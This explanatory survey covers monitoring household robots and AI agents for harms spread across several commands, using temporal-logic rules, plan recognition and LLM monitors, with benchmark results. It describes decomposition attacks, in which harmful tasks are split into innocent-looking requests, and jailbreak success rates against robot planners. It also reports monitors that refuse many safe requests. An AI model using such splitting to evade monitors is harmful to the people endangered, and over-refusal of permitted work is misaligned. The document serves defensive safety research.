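Manufacturers keep these logs "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. A manufacturer that wanted to search them daily for harmful combinations of commands would probably need another legal justification. The regulation also exempts many household appliances intended for domestic use, and it isn't clear whether a general-purpose home robot is one of them.

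The EU's AI Act has broader rules on logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, but doesn't specify a log of an agent's sessions. The logs must be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for checking compliance with the Act.

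For machines, these rules will come through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs, to the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

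Under the omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists users or adds convenience doesn't qualify. A monitor that watches for bleach in cups would seem to qualify, but the planner that sends the robot to pour the bleach might only add convenience. The logging duties could therefore apply to the monitor but not to the planner whose plans it needs to read.

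### The privacy cost at home

The draft black box standard gives a sense of how much a home robot could record. At one image every ten seconds, the robot would take about 21,600 pictures between Monday evening and Thursday morning. At roughly 300 kilobytes each, the size in the draft's example, they would fill less than 7 gigabytes. The robot could easily store them, but keeping that many pictures of a family's kitchen to remember one fact about a cup would be excessive.

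A line of text about the cup reveals far less than the pictures, but it can still expose private information. Entries about medicines can disclose an illness, and the times of commands show when people are at home. The log also includes guests and children who haven't agreed to be recorded. The greatest danger may come from inside the household, since a controlling partner with access to the log could use it to track someone's daily activities.

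The robot could avoid much of this loss of privacy by discarding images as soon as it has processed them and keeping only the marks for a short list of hazards. It could store the marks at home, send the maker nothing unless there is an alarm, and hide who gave each command from other members of the household. An investigator would then have less evidence after a poisoning, and the maker would have fewer examples for improving the monitor.

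These savings apply mainly to known hazards. If the monitor is also meant to find combinations that nobody has listed, its designers can't know in advance which facts it will need, so they may be tempted to keep everything. A household might reasonably accept a permanent record of the robot's use of bleach, medicines and gas taps but refuse one that includes every cup of coffee.

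## Writing harmful combinations as rules a robot can check

A record that cup 3 contains bleach doesn't prevent harm by itself. Someone also has to write a rule for what the robot must not do while the bleach is there. After the robot pours bleach into a cup, the rule might forbid it from serving a drink in that cup until it has washed the cup.

A person would understand this sentence, but a program needs a version with only one possible meaning. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

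### The cup rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic joins true-or-false statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). Temporal logic treats time as a series of steps and adds operators that refer to later steps. If *p* and *q* are statements such as "the robot is washing this cup", the operators needed here are:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* is true at this step and at every later one |
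| F *p* | *p* is true at this step or at some later one |
| *p* U *q* | *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true |
| *p* W *q* | *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does |

For one cup, let *pour* mean that the robot is pouring bleach into it, *serve* that the robot is serving a drink in it, and *wash* that the robot has just finished washing it. The rule is then:

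G ( *pour* → ( ¬*serve* W *wash* ) )

The inner part, ¬*serve* W *wash*, means that the robot doesn't serve the cup until it has washed it. The arrow makes this restriction begin when the robot pours the bleach. The G applies the whole rule at every step, so pouring bleach again later restarts the restriction. With U in place of W, the rule would also require the robot to wash the cup at some point. W allows the robot to leave the cup unwashed forever, which is safe because the robot then never serves it.

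The formula doesn't include who gave the commands or why, so it applies equally to an attack and to a cup left to soak.

### A machine with two states

Standard software can turn a formula like this into a state machine, which is a set of states and the events that move the machine between them. The cup rule needs two:

| Current state | Robot pours bleach | Robot washes cup | Robot serves cup | Any other action |
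|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | No move allowed | Unsafe |

The cup starts in the safe state. On Monday the robot pours in bleach, and the state machine moves to the unsafe state. It stays in that state while the robot moves the cup to the table and does twenty other chores. When someone asks for coffee on Thursday, the machine has no transition for pouring coffee from the unsafe state, so the monitor stops the robot before it pours. If the robot had washed the cup on Tuesday, the machine would have returned to the safe state and the robot could have poured the coffee.

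The machine needs to store only one of two values for each cup, however long the history gets. Many rules for AI agents that use software tools also need little memory. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they typically check the pending action, such as a payment above a limit, and at most one flag from earlier in the session. The bleach rule's flag for each cup, however, has to outlast the session. The same paper tests a richer logic with variables and time limits, which would let an engineer write a single rule covering every cup in the house.

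### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the robot

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it only watches a system's steps and halts the system when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, and it has to meet three conditions:

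- it is possible to judge each history by itself, without comparing it with other histories that might have occurred;
- once a history has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it;
- every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps.

Let *P* be the set of permitted histories, σ a history, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is some *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by any continuation τ is also outside *P*. For the bleached cup, step *i* is the one where the robot serves the coffee. A monitor that checks this step before the robot takes it can prevent the poisoning.

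A monitor that reports a violation only when it is certain can miss a fire from a forgotten hob. Suppose the rule is that whenever the robot lights the hob, it must eventually turn it off, or G ( *light* → F *off* ). After an hour the pan may be burning, but the robot could still satisfy the rule by turning off the hob at the next step. The same is true at every later step, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

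Adding a ten-minute deadline turns this into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by halting the robot, because the hob stays lit while the clock runs. Schneider makes the same point about a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a computer's resources, since a monitor can't stop time. If the limit is a number of steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the system. But halting a robot after five actions to enforce a five-action limit would still leave the hob lit, and the kitchen could burn down.

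A monitor that can add actions can also supply safety steps that a robot leaves out. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots that includes "obligation" rules, each with a trigger, a required response and a maximum number of steps between them. If the robot lights the stove and doesn't turn it off in time, the guard inserts a step to turn it off, then lets the robot resume its plan. The paper reports a 36.8% reduction in risky behaviour compared with leading alternatives.

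A monitor also cannot enforce some privacy rules, for a different reason. Suppose a robot closes the curtains only when nobody is home. A burglar can learn from this that the house is empty, but the record of that evening contains only the closing of the curtains. Whether the action leaks anything depends on what the robot would have done if someone had been home. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as closing the curtains at seven every evening, but Schneider warns that stricter rules also forbid harmless behaviour.

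In practice, many rules fit within the limit. All 15 practical safety policies for AI agents in *Agentproof* (2026) were safety properties that small state machines could check. *VIGIL* (2026) builds on Schneider's result to check AI agents' use of software tools against rules that cover everything the agents have done so far in a run. Safety properties are also easy to combine, because a monitor can run several state machines side by side and stop the robot if any of them detects a violation. For example, an engineer can add a rule about smoke alarms without rewriting the one about bleach.

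The guarantee depends on how well the rule's terms are defined. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The rule fails if the programmer overlooks one of the ways to send a message. For the cup, *serve* should include handing it to someone or setting it at a place at the table, but not carrying it to a person who is scrubbing the bathroom. A quick rinse shouldn't count as *wash*.

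### The Chinese wall

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash published an early security model in which a person's past actions determine what they may do next. They based it on the "Chinese wall" in financial firms, which keeps advisers from using one client's secrets to help a competitor.

An analyst may start by opening the file of either of two competing banks, A or B. Once she opens Bank A's file, she may no longer open Bank B's, but she may still open an oil company's. A colleague who opened Bank B's file first may not open Bank A's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because what each person may open depends on which file they opened first. Such rules are still safety properties, as Basin (2012) notes of history-based access rules in general.

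The same idea works for chemicals in a bucket. The robot may put either bleach or an acidic descaler into an empty bucket, but whichever goes in first rules out the other until the robot has emptied and rinsed it:

G ( *bleach* → ( ¬*acid* W *rinse* ) ) ∧ G ( *acid* → ( ¬*bleach* W *rinse* ) )

Brewer and Nash also considered two people who each follow the rule. If the first analyst copies Bank A's secrets into the oil company's file, her colleague can read them there without opening Bank A's file. The model therefore restricts what people may write as well as what they may read. Two robots that share a bucket create a similar problem, since one can add the bleach and the other the descaler. Attaching the rule to the bucket instead of to either robot solves this.

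### Robots that check rules

Several research groups have combined such rules with language-model planners. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), people write rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and experts verify the formulas. A state machine then checks each action before the robot executes it. If an action would break a rule, the "safety chip" blocks it and sends the planner an explanation so that the planner can choose another action.

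The safety chip can also enforce rules about actions the robot must take later. It treats finishing the task as an action it can block, so a robot that has lit the hob would have to turn the hob off before it could declare the task done. However, the pan could still catch fire before the robot reaches the end of its task.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on everyday household rules in simulated homes with about 105 objects each. It acted safely in 30% of runs when its prompt left out the rules and in 56% when its prompt included them. Adding the safety chip raised this to 94%, and to 100% when experts had verified the formulas. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules at a time, the safety chip again reached 100%, compared with 34% for a planner that was only given the rules.

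Because the state machine that blocks violations also defines what counts as one, the perfect scores show only that the software reliably enforces its rules when it has correct information about the objects. The simulator supplied that information. Some of the real robot's rules were arbitrary, such as requiring it to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book. The tests covered rules that span several steps, but not attempts to cause harm.

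*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which is designed to withstand attackers. RoboGuard starts from three broad rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A language model turns these into temporal-logic formulas for the objects and places on the robot's current map. This model never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to make it ignore the rules. A state machine then checks the robot's plan against the formulas, and RoboGuard replaces any plan that fails.

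In simulation, the best attack made an unprotected planner carry out harmful requests 92.3% of the time, but RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Even when the attacker could inspect RoboGuard's formulas and map, the rate was 5.2%, and the robot could still do all the safe tasks. But Ravichandran and colleagues tested only seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit, and requested each in a single prompt. They also report that RoboGuard sometimes failed to write the temporal rules it needed, and a harm spread over several commands would require rules of that kind.

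*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses logic more loosely. A language model follows a logical template to check a request against the law and social values, the organization's policies, and the needs of the people involved. It then lists conditions the plan must meet and checks them itself, without a separate state machine.

Obi and colleagues tested the first stage on 621 single requests, each with a description of the scene. SafePlan accepted 6% to 8% of the unsafe requests, depending on the language model. Without it, the models accepted 61% to 86%. SafePlan also refused 29% to 43% of the safe requests, all of which the same models had accepted without it. Many households would probably switch off a check that refused about a third of their safe requests.

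Two systems from 2026 make more use of earlier events. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for a simulated robot. One rule forbids pouring a chemical into a container that already holds something incompatible with it, much like the rule for the bucket.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMem, which keeps track of hazards that have left the camera's view. In one example, a robot is about to water a plant next to a power strip it can no longer see. SafeMem completed 59% of simulated tasks safely, compared with 17% for a planner prompted to reason about risks. Without its memory, SafeMem completed 21% safely, so the memory accounts for most of the improvement. SafeMem uses a language model, not fixed rules, to judge whether each action is dangerous.

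| System | What its tests connected |
|---|---|
| Safety chip | The order of steps within one task |
| RoboGuard | A harmful request and the plan it produced |
| SafePlan | One request and a description of the scene |
| RoboSafe | Steps taken under one instruction |
| LabGuard | An action and the current state of the laboratory |
| SafeMem | An action and a hazard seen earlier in the task |

None of these tests split a harmful goal across separate commands given on different days or by different people. RoboSafe's short-term record covers only the current instruction, so on Thursday it wouldn't include a command involving bleach from Monday.

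Altaweel and colleagues built a closer test by inserting 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separate the harmful actions. But the actions in each case still belong to a single plan, and the researchers tested only language models as judges, so the results don't show how a rule-based monitor would perform.

### Eight billion sequences

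Someone still has to decide which combinations need a rule. Suppose a home contains 200 objects and a robot can do 10 things with each. That gives 2,000 pairs of an action and an object, and 2,000³, or 8 billion, ordered three-step sequences. A person who checked one sequence every second, day and night, would need about 250 years to check them all.

Many of these sequences make no sense, such as any that include pouring a chair. But even if only one pair in ten makes sense, there are still 200³, or 8 million, sequences to check. The count also leaves out actions that involve two objects, such as pouring from a bottle into a cup, and harms that take more than three steps. A fourth step raises the original total to 16 trillion.

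*HomeGuard* (2026) says rule-based safety systems struggle in real homes full of objects partly because of this growth and partly because writing every condition by hand is impractical. Altaweel and colleagues add that such rules usually don't carry over well to new settings. The cup rule, for example, would be little help in a garage.

### Writing fewer, broader rules

One remedy is to write rules for classes of objects. If an engineer sorts the 200 objects into 20 classes, such as drinking vessels, corrosive liquids and heat sources, the number of three-step sequences drops from 8 billion to 8 million. More importantly, a rule about corrosive liquids also covers a brand of drain cleaner the household buys next year.

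Classes fail when someone uses an object in an unexpected way, such as serving lemonade in a vase. Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard sometimes missed rules that required it to recognize a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. If the engineer puts the hammer in both classes, the monitor may raise a false alarm when the robot brings it to someone hanging a picture. An attacker can also look for a substance that the engineer left out, as illegal drug makers do with lists of controlled precursors.

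Forbidding hazardous states is a better way to avoid counting sequences. The cup rule then becomes G ( *serve* → ¬*corrosive* ), where *corrosive* means that the cup contains a corrosive liquid. This covers every order of steps that leads to the same dangerous cup, including ones nobody thought of. With 20 classes of substance, only 190 pairs might be dangerous to mix, which is few enough for a chemist to review.

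These rules depend on the robot's record of what each container holds. They also miss harms that leave every object in an ordinary state, such as using a robot to learn a neighbour's routine. Putting medicine in the bin is harmless if it has expired but dangerous if someone needs it that night, so the monitor would need a rule that covers the person's needs as well as the state of the medicine.

Language models can also draft the rules. LabGuard trained a model on 203 laboratory rules and paraphrases of them, then tested the resulting monitors on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. The model's rules caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 7 safe ones, while correctly written rules caught 54 and wrongly flagged 4. The correct rules missed the other 16 unsafe scenarios because the system had no type of rule for the hazard, such as a chemical reaction that gives off heat.

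The drafts can contain subtle mistakes. In an example from Yang and colleagues' work on the safety chip, the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes a formula with U. Unlike the English sentence, the formula requires the robot to put the fish away even if nobody wants the pie. It also replaces the fridge with the freezer. Bad translations can reduce usefulness as well as safety. In a simpler test with rules about entering rooms, the robot completed 76% of its tasks with unverified formulas and 98% with verified ones.

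*SENTINEL* (2025) likewise found that reliable plans depended on accurate translation of the safety rules. The safety chip relies on experts to catch translation errors, on the grounds that checking a formula is easier than writing one. A robot maker could employ experts to check rules that apply in every home, but having them check each family's own rules would be expensive. An expert checking a translation also has no reason to notice a harm that the original rules don't cover.

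## Judging what an unfinished sequence is for

A fixed rule stops only the combinations of commands that someone thought to write down. To catch the others, a monitor has to estimate what a series of commands is leading to while there is still time to stop the robot. Suppose the robot has poured bleach into a cup and carried the cup to the dining table. The person giving the commands may be cleaning a stained cup in an odd place or preparing to poison whoever drinks from it next. The next few commands would probably show which, but if the plan is to poison someone, the last of those commands does the harm.

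Computer scientists call this problem plan recognition or goal recognition. It means working out what someone is trying to achieve from some of their actions.

### Detours as evidence

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) assumes that people mostly pursue their goals efficiently. An action is evidence for a goal if it makes the goal easier to reach, and evidence against the goal if it would be a detour. The method needs a description of what each action does, a list of possible goals, and ordinary planning software, which it runs twice for each goal. It doesn't need a library of known plans.

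One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The cost can simply be the number of actions. Let *O* be the observed actions and *G* a possible goal, and let *c*(*G*, *O*) and *c*(*G*, not *O*) be the costs of the two plans. The saving from the observed actions is

*D* = *c*(*G*, not *O*) − *c*(*G*, *O*)

Ramírez and Geffner subtract in the opposite order, which changes the sign but not the result. The probability that someone with goal *G* would take these actions is then

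P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*D*))

The constant β expresses how strongly people prefer cheap plans. If the observed actions neither save nor waste anything, *D* is zero and the probability is one half. Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior P(*G*), which is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions:

P(*G* | *O*) is proportional to P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*)

For the cup on the table, here are some invented costs, with β set to 1:

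| Goal | Cheapest plan with the two actions | Cheapest plan without them | Saving *D* | P(*O* given *G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison a drink | 6 actions | 10 actions | +4 | 0.982 |
| Clean the cup | 9 actions | 5 actions | −4 | 0.018 |

A poisoner who didn't prepare the cup would need more actions to get bleach into the coffee. A cleaner would leave the cup by the sink, so taking it to the table and back wastes four actions. The evidence therefore favours poisoning by about 55 to 1 (0.982 / 0.018).

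Even with this evidence, poisoning remains unlikely because it is so rare to begin with. If one history in a million involves a poisoning and the rest involve cleaning, the evidence raises the probability of poisoning from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 18,000. A monitor that stopped the robot at that probability would interrupt about 18,000 people cleaning cups for every poisoner.

Further evidence of the same kind wouldn't help much. The probability that a poisoner would take these actions is already 0.982 and can't go above 1, so the odds of poisoning can rise much further only if the actions make less sense for a cleaner. To reach even odds from a prior of one in a million, the observed actions would have to be a detour of about 14 actions for a cleaner, and a poisoner has no reason to do anything so strange.

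The answer also depends heavily on β, which Ramírez and Geffner specify only as a positive constant. The same costs give odds of about 7 to 1 and a final probability of 1 in 135,000 when β is 0.5, but about 3,000 to 1 and 1 in 340 when β is 2. People who wander around the kitchen and change their minds have a low β, so their detours are weak evidence of their goals.

Omitting a goal can distort the estimate as much as a wrong β. Suppose one history in a hundred involves disinfecting the table, and carrying the bleach there in a cup saves four actions for that purpose too. Adding this goal to the list lowers the probability of poisoning from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 28,000. Households have many such purposes, and a monitor that leaves some of them out will rate ordinary behaviour as more suspicious than it is.

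### How early a goal becomes clear

Ramírez and Geffner tried the method on six kinds of problem. In one, set in a kitchen, the software had to work out whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used. Given 10% of the actions, it ranked the true goal among the most likely in 88% of cases, and given half the actions, it always did. A fast planner did as well as a slow, exact one and needed less than two seconds per problem, which would be quick enough for most chores.

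These percentages come from actions sampled across the whole plan, so even a small sample could include one of the last steps. A monitor has only the beginning of a plan to work from, so the percentages don't show that the software identified dinner as the goal halfway through the cooking.

Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, gave goal-recognition software a simulated person's actions in order. The person drank two beers on the couch, then walked to the bathroom to use the toilet. The possible goals were preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet, all equally likely at the start. After four of the last six actions, using the toilet and taking a shower were still tied at 49.5% each. Using the toilet became the more likely goal only when the person reached the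 toilet.

The two beers made almost no difference. Drinking beer isn't a necessary step towards using a toilet, so it doesn't change the relative cost of the plans, although any human observer would find it informative. A robot monitor using this method would miss similar evidence. A refused request for bleach in someone's coffee doesn't lower the cost of a later poisoning, so it has no effect on the formula's result unless the designer raises the prior by hand.

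Wilken and colleagues recognized goals much earlier by combining the planner with patterns learned from a small amount of recorded human behaviour. This works for everyday activities, but a robot maker that has plenty of records of people cleaning cups may have none of people using its robots to poison someone.

Another method counts landmarks, the actions that anyone pursuing a goal has to take. Each goal's score is the share of its landmarks that have already occurred. Suppose poisoning has three landmarks (pour bleach into the cup, pour coffee into it, serve it) and cleaning has two (pour bleach into the cup, rinse it). After the robot pours the bleach, cleaning scores one half and poisoning scores one third. Moving the cup changes neither score. Poisoning scores higher than cleaning only after the robot pours the coffee, which raises its score to two thirds.

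Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on text about what people usually do with bleach, beer and toilets. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, 2026) compared four language models with the landmark method on standard planning problems averaging about 14 possible goals each. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first or tied for first.

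| System | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with 50% | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

The language models scored high early partly because the scoring let them name several goals. With 10% of the actions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B named almost five goals each on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it relied on what was generally plausible and made little use of the new evidence. A monitor that worked this way would judge a household mostly on its first few actions.

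### Reading the whole plan or each step

Poisoning a drink may be too rare and too varied for anyone to list every innocent alternative and give each a prior and a cost. A simpler approach is to ask a language model whether the robot's plan is malicious. Altaweel and colleagues tested this with HarmPlan, their dataset of altered household plans.

The researchers began with 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They inserted 91 harmful behaviours, 50 of which are direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. The other 41 take 6 to 13 actions and are harder to notice. In one, the robot pours detergent into a drinking glass and then empties the glass into the coffee maker. In the easy plans, the harmful actions come one after another at the beginning or end. In the medium plans, two to four harmless steps separate the harmful actions,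 and in the hard plans five or more do. The researchers ran the finished plans in the simulator to check that a robot could carry them out.

Six language models were given a description of the home and judged each complete plan in one pass. Precision was at least 0.90 for all of them, but recall ranged from 0.51 for Phi-4 to 0.96 for Grok-3-mini. The weaker models did reasonably well when the harmful actions were together and much worse when harmless steps separated them.

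Altaweel and colleagues then tried two changes. Removing irrelevant objects from the description of the home raised the weaker models' recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans. Their full system, PROTEA, also takes the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model decides whether it is malicious, and if not, a second call to the model updates the state of the objects before the next action. This gave the weaker models their best results, but the stronger ones got worse:

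| Model | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The models raised false alarms over actions that looked suspicious on their own, such as walking towards a bin. They also flagged pointless actions, like switching on a second light, and wasteful ones, like throwing away clean towels. Altaweel and colleagues think models trained to reason step by step analyse each action too much and predict harm too soon, though they note they can't verify how the companies trained these models.

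Part of the explanation may be that a model judging a thirty-step plan one step at a time has thirty chances to raise a false alarm, rather than the single chance it would have if it judged the complete plan. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, it will flag 26% of harmless thirty-step plans. A step-by-step monitor therefore needs a much stricter standard for each alarm than a whole-plan monitor does.

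The beginning of a plan may reveal little about its purpose. A robot might walk to the bin to throw away the family's keys or a banana skin. A model that flags the walk will catch the first plan early but also stop the second for no reason. A model that reads the whole plan can check what goes into the bin, but only if the robot submits a complete plan before it moves. If someone gives the bleach command on Monday and the coffee command on Thursday, only the person planning both could submit the whole plan on Monday.

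All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The trade-off between reading a whole plan and judging each step will probably stay relevant for longer than the scores.

### Foreseeing physical consequences

Judging where a sequence is heading also requires predicting what each action will do to the room. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* with SAFEL, a framework that examines separate parts of a model's decision-making. Some of their 942 household scenarios contained openly harmful commands, while others contained reasonable commands with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper.

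Twelve of the 13 models refused at least 83% of the harmful commands. Every model accepted all the reasonable ones, but most of their plans for carrying them out failed. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and working plan in 44.75% of these scenarios. Its most common mistake, in 34% of scenarios, was leaving out a necessary step, such as taking off a wrapper. Another 12% failed because o1 made errors in the formal planning language, which are weak evidence of how well it understands safety.

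When Son and colleagues asked the models to predict the effects of dangerous actions, even the best model's answers matched the reference only 55% of the time. The score compares each answer with a fixed list of effects, so it may penalize some reasonable answers. Still, the gap between refusing commands and predicting effects is large, and a monitor must be able to predict effects to object to the coffee command.

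*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found the same gap. It had nine models judge 1,000 single actions, each with a description of the surroundings that made it safe or unsafe. Gemini-3-pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 77.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, was better balanced, catching 91.8% and accepting 93.4%.

The models also had to write plans for 243 household tasks. The homes contained an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards, and the tasks took about 21 steps. Without help, Gemini-3-pro completed 36% of the tasks safely. Giving it examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to review its own plan raised this to 78%. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge of single actions, never safely completed more than 32% of the tasks.

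The gains from reviewing a plan are encouraging for monitors, because a review before execution is close to what a monitor does. After a review, GPT-5-mini's plans avoided all hazards in 70% of tasks, up from 61%. But the share of tasks it completed fell from 80% to 61%, so the plans may have been safer partly because they did less.

False alarms on single actions would also add up. If a monitor wrongly rejected 22.7% of safe actions, as Gemini-3-pro did, it would interrupt more than 99% of harmless twenty-step plans. This estimate is pessimistic because Farag and colleagues built the safe examples around hazards, while much real housework involves little danger. But other models also reject many safe cases. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a small model trained to guard robot planners, which accepted 61.5% of safe cases, compared with 42.8% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

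### The harm window

Most of these tests measure only whether a monitor notices harm. Research on software agents, which carry out tasks on computers by sending emails, running programs and using websites, has gone furthest in measuring when the monitor notices it.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues studied decomposition attacks on such agents in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). They split harmful tasks into series of innocent-looking requests, which people then checked. Their sequential monitors are language models that read the requests as they accumulate and judge them together. Inserting unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognize, as the harmless steps in HarmPlan did for the weaker models. A monitor got credit for any alarm at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even one at the first request.

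Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use a stricter test. They built about 6,200 traces, complete records of an agent's conversation and actions. The decomposition attacks among them came from Chen and colleagues' requests, and each attack typically has seven requests. They marked a harm window in each harmful trace, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor succeeds only if its first alarm falls within the window.

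In one trace, the agent drafts an email to trick people into giving up their passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in. The window closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would be far too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless traces. The table gives results for decomposition attacks when the monitor is Gemma 4, an open model from Google. AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a harmful trace a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

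| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that one call to the model extracts from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history raised recall from 78% to over 90%, but the monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often when the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no direct harm. In one of the 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all.

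The timing figures would be lower in practice, because the researchers chose the best alarm threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed it in advance, the share of alarms inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. But the start of the window is itself uncertain. A language model chose it for each decomposition trace, and on 40 traces that a different model also labelled, the two picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. Counting alarms that came up to four messages early raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

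How much an early alarm matters depends on what the monitor does next. If it blocks the agent, an early alarm prevents the attack just as well as a timely one, and the 10% limit already restricts how often harmless users are affected. Pramod and colleagues count an early alarm as a failure because stopping an agent before it has done anything wrong is disruptive and hard to justify.

They found more evidence that monitors react to alarming requests as well as to harmful actions. In some traces, the agent refused just before what would have been its first harmful action. With most models, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces. Those are false alarms for a company that wants to judge its agent's behaviour, but a household might want to know that somebody had asked for something harmful, even if the robot refused.

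### When the harm is physical

Some harm done on computers is irreversible, such as data theft, but an administrator can often restore a deleted file or cancel a password. Once someone has drunk tainted coffee, nobody can undo it. Stopping a software agent usually stops what it was doing, whereas a robot can leave behind objects that remain dangerous after it stops.

| When the monitor stops the robot | What could still go wrong |
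|---|---|
| Before it pours the bleach | Nothing, but nobody can soak a cup |
| When the cup is on the table | Someone pours their own coffee into it |
| After the robot pours the coffee | Someone picks up the cup and drinks |
| After the robot serves it | The person drinks before the robot can warn them |

The best response therefore changes with each step. On Monday the monitor could let the robot soak the cup but require it to keep the cup by the sink. Once the cup is on the table, the robot should remove it, since stopping in place would leave the cup within everyone's reach. Even a correct alarm can come too late to help if the robot only has time to stop.

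This also means the software definition of the harm window doesn't fit the cup very well. The robot arguably does nothing harmful until it pours the coffee, so the window would open seconds before someone could drink. An alarm on Monday would count as much too early, although a gentle one would cause almost no disruption and leave days to deal with the cup. For a robot, it makes more sense to set the deadline at the time of the injury minus the time needed to notice the danger, decide what to do and make things safe.

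Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to sudden accidents in *HomeSafe-Bench*. They collected 438 simulated or computer-generated videos of robots in dangerous household situations. In each video, people marked when the robot visibly started heading towards danger, when the harm became unavoidable, and when it happened. The deadline for a useful warning was 200 milliseconds before the harm became unavoidable.

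| Model | Too early | In the best window | Later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 missed fewer hazards than GPT-5.1, mainly because it often warned too early. Every video ended in harm, so a model that warned at the first frame of each one would have detected every hazard. The test can't measure how often these models would interrupt ordinary housework, though the many early warnings aren't a good sign. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may have better timing.

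Speed is a separate problem. Pu and colleagues built a guard that uses a small model to monitor the video continuously and a larger one to examine doubtful cases. It took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, so a guard that first detected a hazard at the deadline would respond 2.9 seconds after the point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the system's tendency to react about 2.4 seconds early makes up for much of the delay, but this relies on lucky guesses about accidents that haven't started yet.

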